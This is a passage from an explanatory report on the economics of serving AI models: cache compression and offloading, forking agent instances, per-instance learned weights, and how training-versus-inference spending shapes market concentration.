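Newer models also combine the entries of neighbouring tokens. In DeepSeek V4, some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and others merge every 128. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at a million tokens the cache is about 2% the size it would be with a common older design. That older design is much less compact than Kimi's, so a comparison with V4's predecessor is more useful. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the larger version of V4 needs 10% of its predecessor's cache and the smaller version needs 7%.

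*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) describes two further savings. Several layers share one cache, and the model stores most of it at four bits per number. The model also builds the main cache for its last 20 layers from the output of its first 20, so most input tokens can skip much of the work in those last 20 layers.

With smaller caches, sharing weights is worthwhile for larger groups. If Kimi's cache were a tenth of its present size, reading the private caches would overtake reading the shared weights at about 1,100 instances instead of 110.

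Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache the chip reads, but not how much the operator has to store. For each new token, a small component scores the stored entries, and the model reads only those with the highest scores. The model may read any entry for a later token, so the operator has to keep them all, though not necessarily on the chip.

### Keeping it somewhere cheaper

*Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) gives an example with DeepSeek V4 and 32 conversations of about 64,000 tokens each. The chip permanently holds only 0.5 gigabytes of cache, and another 14.1 gigabytes are in the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower and cheaper. Each conversation needs about 0.46 gigabytes across the two, a fifth of what Kimi would need.

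Agents often have to wait for other programs, such as a test, to finish. During the wait, the operator can move the agent's cache off the chip and use the space for another agent. TrendForce (2026) describes an Nvidia system with five levels of storage, from the chip's own memory through ordinary memory and local disks to storage shared by many machines. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* notes that fetching a long cache from ordinary memory can be faster than computing it again. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX industry impact* reports that moving caches to ordinary memory raised vLLM's output by 81.7% in one set of AgentX tests.

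vLLM's own results show how many agents fit on current hardware with these methods. Twelve GB300 chips served 256 simultaneous DeepSeek V4 Pro sessions, or 21 per chip, while 16 chips served 48 Kimi K3 sessions, or three per chip. Both ran at around 60 tokens a second. Kimi K3 has less than twice as many weights, so size alone doesn't explain the sevenfold difference. DeepSeek's smaller cache is probably part of the reason, but the models differ in other ways too.

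Sharing the cache for identical opening text also saves memory, but it helps less as contexts grow. One of the conversations in LMCache's data begins with about 17,000 tokens of standing instructions and descriptions of tools. In Kimi, this opening would need 0.6 gigabytes. Stored once for 110 instances, it would save about 66 gigabytes. By the time a context has grown to 115,000 tokens, though, the opening is only 15% of it. (AgentX prevents separate sessions from sharing text, so its high rates of reuse come from within each session.)

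### Splitting an instance in the middle of a task

Two instances can share much more than an opening if one starts as a copy of the other. Suppose an agent has spent an hour reading a company's software and has built up 128,000 tokens of context. The operator can turn it into ten agents that all start with that context.

Serving software stores the cache in blocks, so it can split an instance by making a second table that lists the same blocks. With 64 tokens per block, the table has 2,000 entries, so copying it takes almost no time or memory. New tokens go into new blocks, and the old blocks never change, so the copies don't interfere with each other.

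If each of the ten agents then adds 2,000 tokens, each needs another 70 megabytes. With the 4.5 gigabytes they share, the total is about 5.2 gigabytes. Ten agents with separate caches would need about 46 gigabytes, and the chips would have to process 1.28 million input tokens to create those caches from scratch.

Agents already work this way to some extent. vLLM describes sub-agents that either branch off from the main agent's context and reuse its cache or start with a fresh context. Starting fresh can be cheaper over time, because a sub-agent that inherits 128,000 tokens must read a long cache for every token it writes, while one that starts with a short task description has much less to read.

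Splitting is a little harder with some newer models because parts of them keep a running summary that changes with each token. The software can split an instance only where it has saved that summary, and saving it at every token would take too much space. vLLM saves it at the end of each round and wherever the same opening text appears for a second time.

Rejoining the instances is less complete than splitting them, because each sub-agent reports its results as text. The main agent reads this report as new input but doesn't get everything the sub-agent had in its context.

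### Instances with weights of their own

An instance could instead learn by changing its weights, as a model does in training. If each instance of Kimi had its own 500 gigabytes of weights, a rack with 13.4 terabytes of memory would hold at most 26 instances, even with no memory set aside for caches or training.

Batching would no longer help, because the rack couldn't use one instance's weights for another instance's tokens. Each token uses only about 16 gigabytes of Kimi's weights, so on ideal chips the rack could still write about 36,000 tokens a second in total. It writes about 670,000 when 870 instances share one set of weights.

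Giving each user a private copy of the model's weights would be too expensive for a free chatbot but perhaps not for skilled work. vLLM's figures imply that a GB300 chip costs $2.31 an hour to own and run, so a rack of 72 costs $166 an hour. The rack's 20.7 terabytes of memory can hold 41 private copies of Kimi K3's weights, at about $4 an hour each. By comparison, the Kimi K3 sessions in vLLM's tests cost 77 cents an hour each, and the DeepSeek sessions cost 11 cents. An employer who pays a programmer $80 an hour might be willing to pay $4 an hour for an agent that learned on the job. But a billion users with one private copy each would need about 38 million of Epoch AI's racks if all the copies were loaded at once.

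### How many weights have to change

A method that changes only some of the weights would lose less of the saving. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that trains on the text in front of it while it is in use, which is called test-time training, and stores what it reads in a small part of its weights.

The model attends directly only to the last 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens of input, the software trains some of the weights on that text. Older text is retained only in these adjusted weights, so the model doesn't need an ever-growing cache. The researchers also trained the starting weights so that the model would predict text well after these adjustments. Without this preparation, the method did only slightly better in a small test than leaving the weights unchanged, so an operator can't simply apply it to an existing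 model.

The model with 3 billion weights used longer contexts as well as one with full attention, and it was 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. Any method like this is weak at recalling details, because the model compresses the text instead of keeping all of it.

The software adjusts weights only in the last quarter of the model's blocks. Each of these blocks has two feed-forward layers, which process tokens one at a time. The software changes one layer and keeps the other fixed to protect what the model learned in training. If feed-forward layers hold two thirds of a model's weights, as is common, about an eighth of all the weights change. In a 500-gigabyte model, that would be about 62 gigabytes per instance, as much as Kimi's cache for 1.8 million tokens.

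*Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proposes changing only the weights that produce queries, the numbers a model compares with the stored keys to decide which earlier tokens matter. In a simple model design, these are about a twelfth of the weights. A copy stores these changed weights in addition to its KV cache, so its private memory grows. The paper finds that a little training on a long context improves results more than using the same amount of computing for longer reasoning.

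Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which some earlier test-time training methods use, needs less memory. It leaves a large table of weights unchanged and trains two thin tables whose product is added to the large one. If the large table is 7,000 numbers wide and the thin tables are 16 wide, the new weights take up 2 × 16/7,000, or about 0.5%, as much space as the old ones. The rack can still process the large table for everyone at once.

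The next table compares these options for a 500-gigabyte model that uses all its weights for every token, running on the 13.4-terabyte rack. The rows for changed weights leave out any cache the instance needs.

| What each instance has to itself | Private memory (GB) | Instances at which private reading equals shared reading | Instances that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache for 8,000 tokens | 0.28 | 1,800 | 46,000 |
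| Cache for 128,000 tokens | 4.5 | 110 | 2,900 |
| Low-rank additions (0.5%) | 2.5 | 200 | 5,200 |
| An eighth of the weights | 62 | 7 | 200 |
| All the weights | 500 | No shared reading | 26 |

Instances that learn can therefore keep most of the benefit of sharing if they change half a percent of the weights, but little of it if they change an eighth. It isn't clear how many weights an instance needs to change. Tandon and colleagues chose the last quarter of the blocks because changing fewer made the model worse at using long contexts. But in a comparison of models with 760 million weights, spreading smaller changes over every block worked equally well.

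Private weights are also harder for copies to share than a cache. Adding a token to a cache leaves the old blocks unchanged, while a training step changes all the adjustable weights at once. Two copies of a learning instance could share their weights only until one of them learned something, and then each would need its own 62 gigabytes. If the operator stopped the learning before making the copies, any number of them could use the same adjusted weights.

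### Merging what the copies learn

If an operator could merge the changes into one model every night, instances would need private weights for a day at most. For a single training step, merging works exactly. Suppose K instances start from the same weights W, and instance k adjusts them by a small amount ηgₖ, where gₖ depends on the text it has read. The average of their new weights is

W − η(g₁ + … + gₖ)/K, summed over all K instances,

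which is what ordinary training would have produced from one step on all their text together.

After the first step, the match is no longer exact, because each instance calculates its next change from different weights. Merging after every step would avoid this, but then the instances would always have the same weights, so the operator could keep serving them in one batch. Merging less often lets the instances specialise more, but makes it less certain that their average will be any good.

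Averaging also weakens whatever only one instance has learned. With a thousand instances, a change that all of them made survives in full, but a change that only one made shrinks to a thousandth of its size. Averaging might work for general skills, such as using a new programming tool, but it works badly for test-time training, where the changes mostly record one particular document or conversation. Customers also may not want those details in a model that everyone uses.

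With customers' permission, a company can also save the text of its instances' work and use it to train the next version of the shared model. This is slower than merging weights, but it doesn't require private weights, and the company can test the new version before releasing it.

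## If inference dominates spending, will a few models still serve everyone?

Suppose that training accounts for a share s of what a company spends on making and running one model. If the company replaces that model with k models that each cost as much to train, it pays for training k times. Its running costs stay the same, provided each model has enough users to fill its racks. Together, the k models therefore cost

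ks + (1 − s) = 1 + (k − 1)s

times as much as one.

| Training's share of the cost of one model | 2 models | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.6 | 6.4 | 60 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.09 | 2.0 |

When training takes 60% of the cost, few companies would pay for ten models if one would do. When it takes 1%, ten models cost only 9% more than one, so they are worth having if they suit their users even slightly better. This is a reason to expect more variety if inference comes to dominate spending. But the formula takes training's share of the cost, s, as given, whereas companies decide how much to train.

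### Why more use leads to more training

In the earlier argument about increasing returns, output was proportional to I × Tᵃ, where T is training compute, I is running compute, and a measures how well one can replace the other. To do an amount of work Y as cheaply as possible, the company minimises T + I while keeping I × Tᵃ equal to Y. Substituting I = Y/Tᵃ and setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives

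T = aI.

Training's share of the total is then a/(1 + a). Y cancels out, so the best split doesn't depend on demand. If a is 1, the company should spend half on training and half on inference. With 100 times as much work, it should still split its spending evenly, multiplying both T and I by ten, because the better model needs only a tenth as much computing for each piece of work.

Erdil derived this rule in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, after noticing the apparent coincidence that training and inference used about the same amount of compute. OpenAI was generating about 36 trillion tokens a year, while developers were training models on about 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token took three times as much arithmetic as generating one. In Erdil's example, a company that spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference can get the same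 results by spending 10 on each, which cuts the total from 101 to 20. For one kind of spending to be ten times the other, a would have to be below 0.1 or above 10.

The rule also changes the price of variety. A company that divides its users among ten models has less reason to train each one heavily. The lowest cost of doing an amount of work Y is proportional to Y^(1/(1 + a)), so k models that each do Y/k of the work cost

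k × (1/k)^(1/(1 + a)) = kˢ

times as much as one, where s is a/(1 + a). If s is a half, ten models cost 3.2 times as much as one, not the 5.5 times that the first formula gives. That is still expensive, and it doesn't get cheaper as demand grows.

### Evidence for the trade-off

Epoch AI lists measurements that Villalobos and Atkinson collected in 2023 of how far developers can trade between training and running compute. The last column below shows the results of applying Erdil's rule to these measurements, where a is the change in running compute divided by the change in training compute, both in factors of ten.

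| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Matching change in running compute | Best share for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16-fold | 5-fold | 37% |
| Searching through possible moves in a game | 40-fold | 40-fold | 50% |
| Removing weights after training | about 10-fold | about 10-fold | 50% |
| Many attempts, cheap to check | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold | 67% |
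| Many attempts, expensive to check | 10-fold | 28-fold | 59% |

All the results fall between about a third and two thirds. OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 is within this range, and Anthropic's research share in early 2026, at somewhat more than two thirds, is just above it. The comparison is loose because research budgets also pay for experiments, which the theory leaves out.

Developers have long used the first technique in the table. DeepMind's rule of 20 training tokens per weight ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added that cost. If a model has N weights, trains on D tokens and processes U tokens over its lifetime, the total arithmetic is

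6ND + 2NU.

They looked for the N and D that minimise this total for a model of a given quality. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-weight model and expects 2 trillion tokens of use can cut total arithmetic by 17% by training a 7-billion-weight model on more text instead. Their figures imply that training takes about 15% more arithmetic and running the model takes 46% less, so training's share of the total rises from 48% to 66%. For a higher-quality model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the saving is 28%.

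The developer has to choose N before knowing how popular the model will be, so the method relies on a forecast of demand. Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 small models, some on up to 10,000 tokens per weight. The models kept improving, though more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary training runs had predicted.

That work is now two years old, but the practice has spread. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, reports that developers often train models on far more than 20 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, extended the analysis to models that make several attempts at each task. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

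1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same amount of computation. If a large model succeeds 30% of the time and one half its size succeeds 20% of the time, two attempts by the smaller model succeed 36% of the time. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models and found that repeated attempts favour even smaller models trained for even longer. All the models had fewer than a billion weights, the tasks were simple, and an attempt counted as a success even if nobody could have told it apart from the failures. The paper also sets the training and inference budgets separately, so it shows how to use each one but not how to divide money between them.

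### When the rule fails

If the rule fails, Erdil thinks the most likely reason is that companies have run out of known ways to replace inference with training. The standard formula for a model's prediction error shows how this can happen. It adds an unavoidable error, a term that shrinks as the model gets more weights, and a term that shrinks as it trains on more text. Unlimited text would remove only the last term, so a model below a certain size can never reach the target quality.

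Sardana and colleagues cite an estimate that this minimum is about 30% of the size that the 20-token rule gives. If so, using a smaller model could cut running costs by at most a factor of about 3.3. Beyond that point, running costs would grow in proportion to demand, and inference would gradually come to dominate spending. They found no such limit in their own experiments, but they don't rule one out at more extreme ratios of training tokens to parameters.

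Developers could also run out of text. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a company with a monopoly that chooses the size of its model, the amount of training data and the number of tokens it sells. They assume that extra weights are useless without extra data, and the reverse, so the company can't save on inference by training a small model for longer. If the supply of data is fixed at D, the most profitable amount to spend on training is proportional to

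D²/E,

where E is the number of operations a dollar buys. When chips become twice as cost-effective, the company spends half as much on training, because it has nothing more to train on.

In that situation, the split does depend on demand. With D fixed, the ratio of running costs to training costs grows in proportion to use, and running costs overtake training costs once the model has processed three tokens for every token of training data. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it would reach that point after 45 trillion tokens of use. Google's business customers now use that many in about a day, though their traffic is spread over several models and probably includes a lot of cached text.

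The leading companies still use about half of their computing or more for research. If they could train only on a fixed stock of text, training would by now be a tiny part of their budgets, so they must have found other uses for the compute. Reinforcement learning, which can use far more compute without needing more human-written text, is probably a major one.

Erdil also mentions smaller complications. Companies can't forecast demand perfectly, and inference may depend more on memory bandwidth than training does. Chips also keep getting cheaper, so a company pays less for computing it can put off until customers need it, which favours inference.

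### More computing for each task

Inference can also come to dominate spending through inference scaling, which improves results by using more computing on each task, for example for longer reasoning. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord considers what would follow if most further progress came from inference scaling and little from larger training runs. He was responding to reports from late 2024 that leading companies had gained only modestly from more pre-training.

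Suppose a company spends equal amounts on training and running a model, then uses 100 times as much computing for every task. If the number of tasks stays the same, training falls from 50% of total spending to about 1%, and dividing the tasks among ten models instead of one raises the total by only 9%. AI has had costs like those of software, which tend to leave a handful of sellers. Ord argues that shifting costs from training to use would weaken that tendency and might give smaller companies more room.

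In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later version for the research centre GovAI, Ord (2025) also considers the day a new model is ready and its training chips can start running copies. If each task takes 100 times as much computing, those chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The company could instead run the full number of copies at a hundredth of the speed, which would complete the same reduced number of tasks.

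The 1% figure compares the model with a version of itself that uses less inference per task. If a model reached the same ability through more training instead, the chips would also run fewer copies of it, because it would have more weights. In the Forethought essay, Ord suggests as a rule of thumb that increasing inference tenfold improves ability about as much as increasing training compute by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five. So 100 times the inference is equivalent to about 25 times the training compute, which under the 20-token rule means about five times as many weights. The chips could run only a fifth as many copies of that larger model. The inference-scaled model would therefore complete about 5% as many tasks as the larger model, which is still a large reduction.

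Ord expects the same shift to raise the price of the first human-level systems. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he gives the example of a system that would have needed 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4. If developers reached the same capability through inference instead, a system that might have cost $1 an hour could cost $10,000 an hour. Employers would have little use for it at first, and its developer couldn't quickly turn profits into more chips and copies. Researchers and governments could study it before it became cheap enough to change the economy.

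### Objections to Ord's argument

Ord and Erdil reach different conclusions mainly because Ord's scenario assumes that developers can't improve models much through further training. If they can, Ord's rule of thumb implies a fairly even split between training and inference, with the cheapest combination putting 1/(1 + 0.7), or 59%, of computing into training. A company spending 99% on inference would then save money by training more. Anthropic's accounts for 2026, with most of its computing going to research, suggest that it still has useful training to do.

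High prices also wouldn't last, as Ord accepts. If the price of a given ability falls by about 70% a year, as Zhang and colleagues found on OpenRouter, a hundredfold premium disappears in just under four years. If it falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman found on benchmarks, the premium disappears in less than two. An hour of a leading coding agent cost about $11 in November 2026, much closer to Ord's one dollar than to $10,000, though such agents still fail at much ordinary office work.

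Techniques for using more inference often stop helping once computing has increased by a few factors of ten. Ord notes that developers have been raising this limit. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. The gains are largest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer, so costs would shift more in some kinds of work than in others.

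Inference scaling can even reduce the need for different models, because one set of weights with several effort settings can do some of their work. A developer can't train a model more for hard questions and less for easy ones, but a user can choose how long it reasons about each. Ord describes spending 1,000 times the usual amount on a hard mathematical problem and the usual amount on a simple question.

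### Inference during training

Everything so far concerns inference at deployment, when a customer is waiting for a result. Ord separates this from inference during training. Like the reinforcement learning described earlier, inference during training counts towards the fixed cost and improves every later copy.

Ord's main example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. At each stage, the program played 25,000 games against itself, using a search through possible moves that ran the model thousands of times. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search had selected, so it could find many of them without searching. The improved model made the search better in the next stage.

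After 40 days of training, the program's rating was 5,185 with search. Without search it was 3,055, about the level of a human professional. Training had therefore turned a lot of search that required heavy computing into ability that needed little computing to use, although search still added a great deal.

It isn't clear how much this method can improve language models, and in 2025 Ord didn't know of a company that had used it successfully on them. A simpler form, in which a strong model writes training data for the next one, is already common. To the extent that either works, heavy spending on inference doesn't have to lead to many models. A company that can spend a billion dollars on inference once and build the result into a model's weights has a strong incentive to serve that model to as many users as possible.

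### Fixed costs that grow with the market

Neither Erdil nor Ord explains how many companies can survive in a market. In a simple model from economics, customers spend a total of S, and N identical companies compete by choosing how much to sell. Each company has sales of S/N and keeps a share 1/N of them after running costs, which leaves S/N² to cover its fixed cost, F. New companies enter until nothing is left over, so

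N = √(S/F).

A market 100 times the fixed cost supports ten companies. If it then grows 100-fold while the fixed cost stays the same, it supports a hundred.

Sutton (1991), in *Sunk costs and market structure*, explains why F often grows with the market. In some industries, a company can win customers by spending more on advertising or on a better product. The reward for doing so is greater in a larger market, so companies spend more, and any that hold back lose customers. If F is always 4% of S, the formula gives N = √(1/0.04) = 5, however large the market becomes. Sutton's theory predicts only that concentration in such industries will not fall below a certain level, not the exact number of companies.

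According to its publisher, Sutton's book tests the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996) tested the theory separately in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* and found support for most of its predictions. In industries where companies compete by raising their fixed costs, the minimum level of concentration was higher and fell more slowly as markets grew.

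Erdil's rule, which concerns only cost, gives a weaker version of the same result. If a is 1 and prices stay the same, the best amount of training grows with the square root of demand. The formula for N then implies that a market 100 times as large supports only about three times as many companies. If companies also compete on quality, their number may not grow at all.

Sutton's explanation applies to AI only if customers respond strongly to quality, as they do on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model one standard deviation more capable than another has about 15 times its share of use, after controlling for price and developer. The leading models they studied lost half their revenue share within 12 weeks of their launch period and 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the lost share.

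In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI companies. They expect economies of scope as well as economies of scale, because one model can serve many uses, such as correcting computer code and planning a holiday. Rising training costs reduce the number of companies that a market of a given size can support, but the market is growing too. Korinek and Vipra don't predict whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

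A rough calculation suggests that the effects of growing revenue and growing spending nearly cancel out. If AI revenue grows fivefold a year while companies' spending grows three- to fourfold, the formula for N gives a number of companies that grows by only 12% to 29% a year. These growth rates can't continue for long, and the spending figures include the cost of serving customers.

Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that ordinary software companies don't have. A company that uses its best model to help develop the next one could keep extending its lead until nobody can catch up. But a user gains little directly from other people using the same chatbot, so AI lacks the main force that concentrated social media.

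*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that spending does not protect the leaders. It reports that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown about 2.4-fold a year, while each extra dollar bought less of an advantage over models that anyone can download. If that continued, companies would have less reason to outspend each other, and Sutton's limit on the number of companies would weaken.

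### What has happened to concentration

In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra wrote their first draft, GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. But beating a 20-month-old model doesn't necessarily make a developer a leader, and even in 2024 far fewer than 16 companies were competing for first place.

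Market shares also spread out. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage shares, which equals 10,000 for a monopoly. The index fell by 54% in three years, from 4,558 at the start of 2023 to about 2,090, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized companies to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and DeepSeek reached 13% within 18 months. The four largest companies still held 81% between them, down from about 95%.

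Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have gained a lot of use but much less revenue. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that they processed 48% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-April 2026 but brought in only 15% of the revenue. Revenue concentration among developers on OpenRouter had risen by 72%, although *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* finds the opposite trend. OpenRouter was tiny at the start of 2024, so its early shares are a weak baseline.

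*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, helps explain the difference between tokens and revenue. Customers used cheap open models for large volumes of work but kept paying far more for models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Price was only weakly related to use. This fits Sutton's account, in which customers pay for quality and a cheaper rival doesn't take the whole market.

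Use is even more concentrated among models than among companies, but the leading models change quickly. In the data from Zhang and colleagues, 41 developers sold 358 paid versions of their models between February 2024 and October 2026. In the median week, ten of those versions took 88% of the revenue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% at one point in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

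OpenRouter's customers can switch easily, so they probably respond faster to a better model than large companies with long contracts do. OpenRouter also leaves out AI companies' own chatbots, which serve over a billion people with a handful of models. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that demand is very unequal among open-weight models too, and that people keep using old versions alongside new ones.

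### Few companies or few models

The number of models depends partly on who develops them. OpenAI used about half of its computing for research in 2025, and about a tenth of its research spending in 2024 went to final training runs. If both figures still hold, s is 0.5 for a new company that has to do all its own research, but about 0.05 for another model from the same company. Ten companies with one model each would spend 5.5 times as much as one company with one model, while one company with ten models would spend 1.45 times as much.

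The capability a developer carries over into its next models also keeps its value longer than any single model does. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this capability loses about 40% to 50% of its value in a year, compared with 96% for a single version. A company can therefore replace its models several times a year and keep much of what it paid for.

This makes it cheap for a company to offer several models, but each one still has to earn back its training cost. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a supplier trains a model only if the margin per unit of use, multiplied by expected lifetime use, covers that cost.

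Suppose an extra model costs 5% of a company's total spending, and serving customers costs 50%. If the new model handles a fifth of the work, it replaces serving worth 10% of total spending, so it pays for itself if it does that work at half the cost. A small model for simple questions can easily do this, and it also costs less to train. A model that handles 1% of the work replaces serving worth only 0.5% of total spending, so even if it cost nothing to run, it wouldn't pay for itself unless customers paid more for it.

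These numbers fit what companies do. Google's app offers three tiers, and Roberts and colleagues say that companies normally release models in families of several sizes. If inference grew to 90% of total spending and an extra model cost only 0.5% of the total, a model that handled 1% of the inference work would pay for itself by cutting the cost of that work by a little over half. Companies could then afford dozens of specialised models, though the leading general model might still do most jobs better.

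How long a specialised model would last depends on the work. In programming, a leading model on OpenRouter loses half its share in about nine weeks, because customers move to the newest model. In role-play, this takes seven months, and in translation, leading models show no such decline. A specialised model is therefore much more likely to earn back its training cost in translation than in programming, where a better general model may replace it within weeks.
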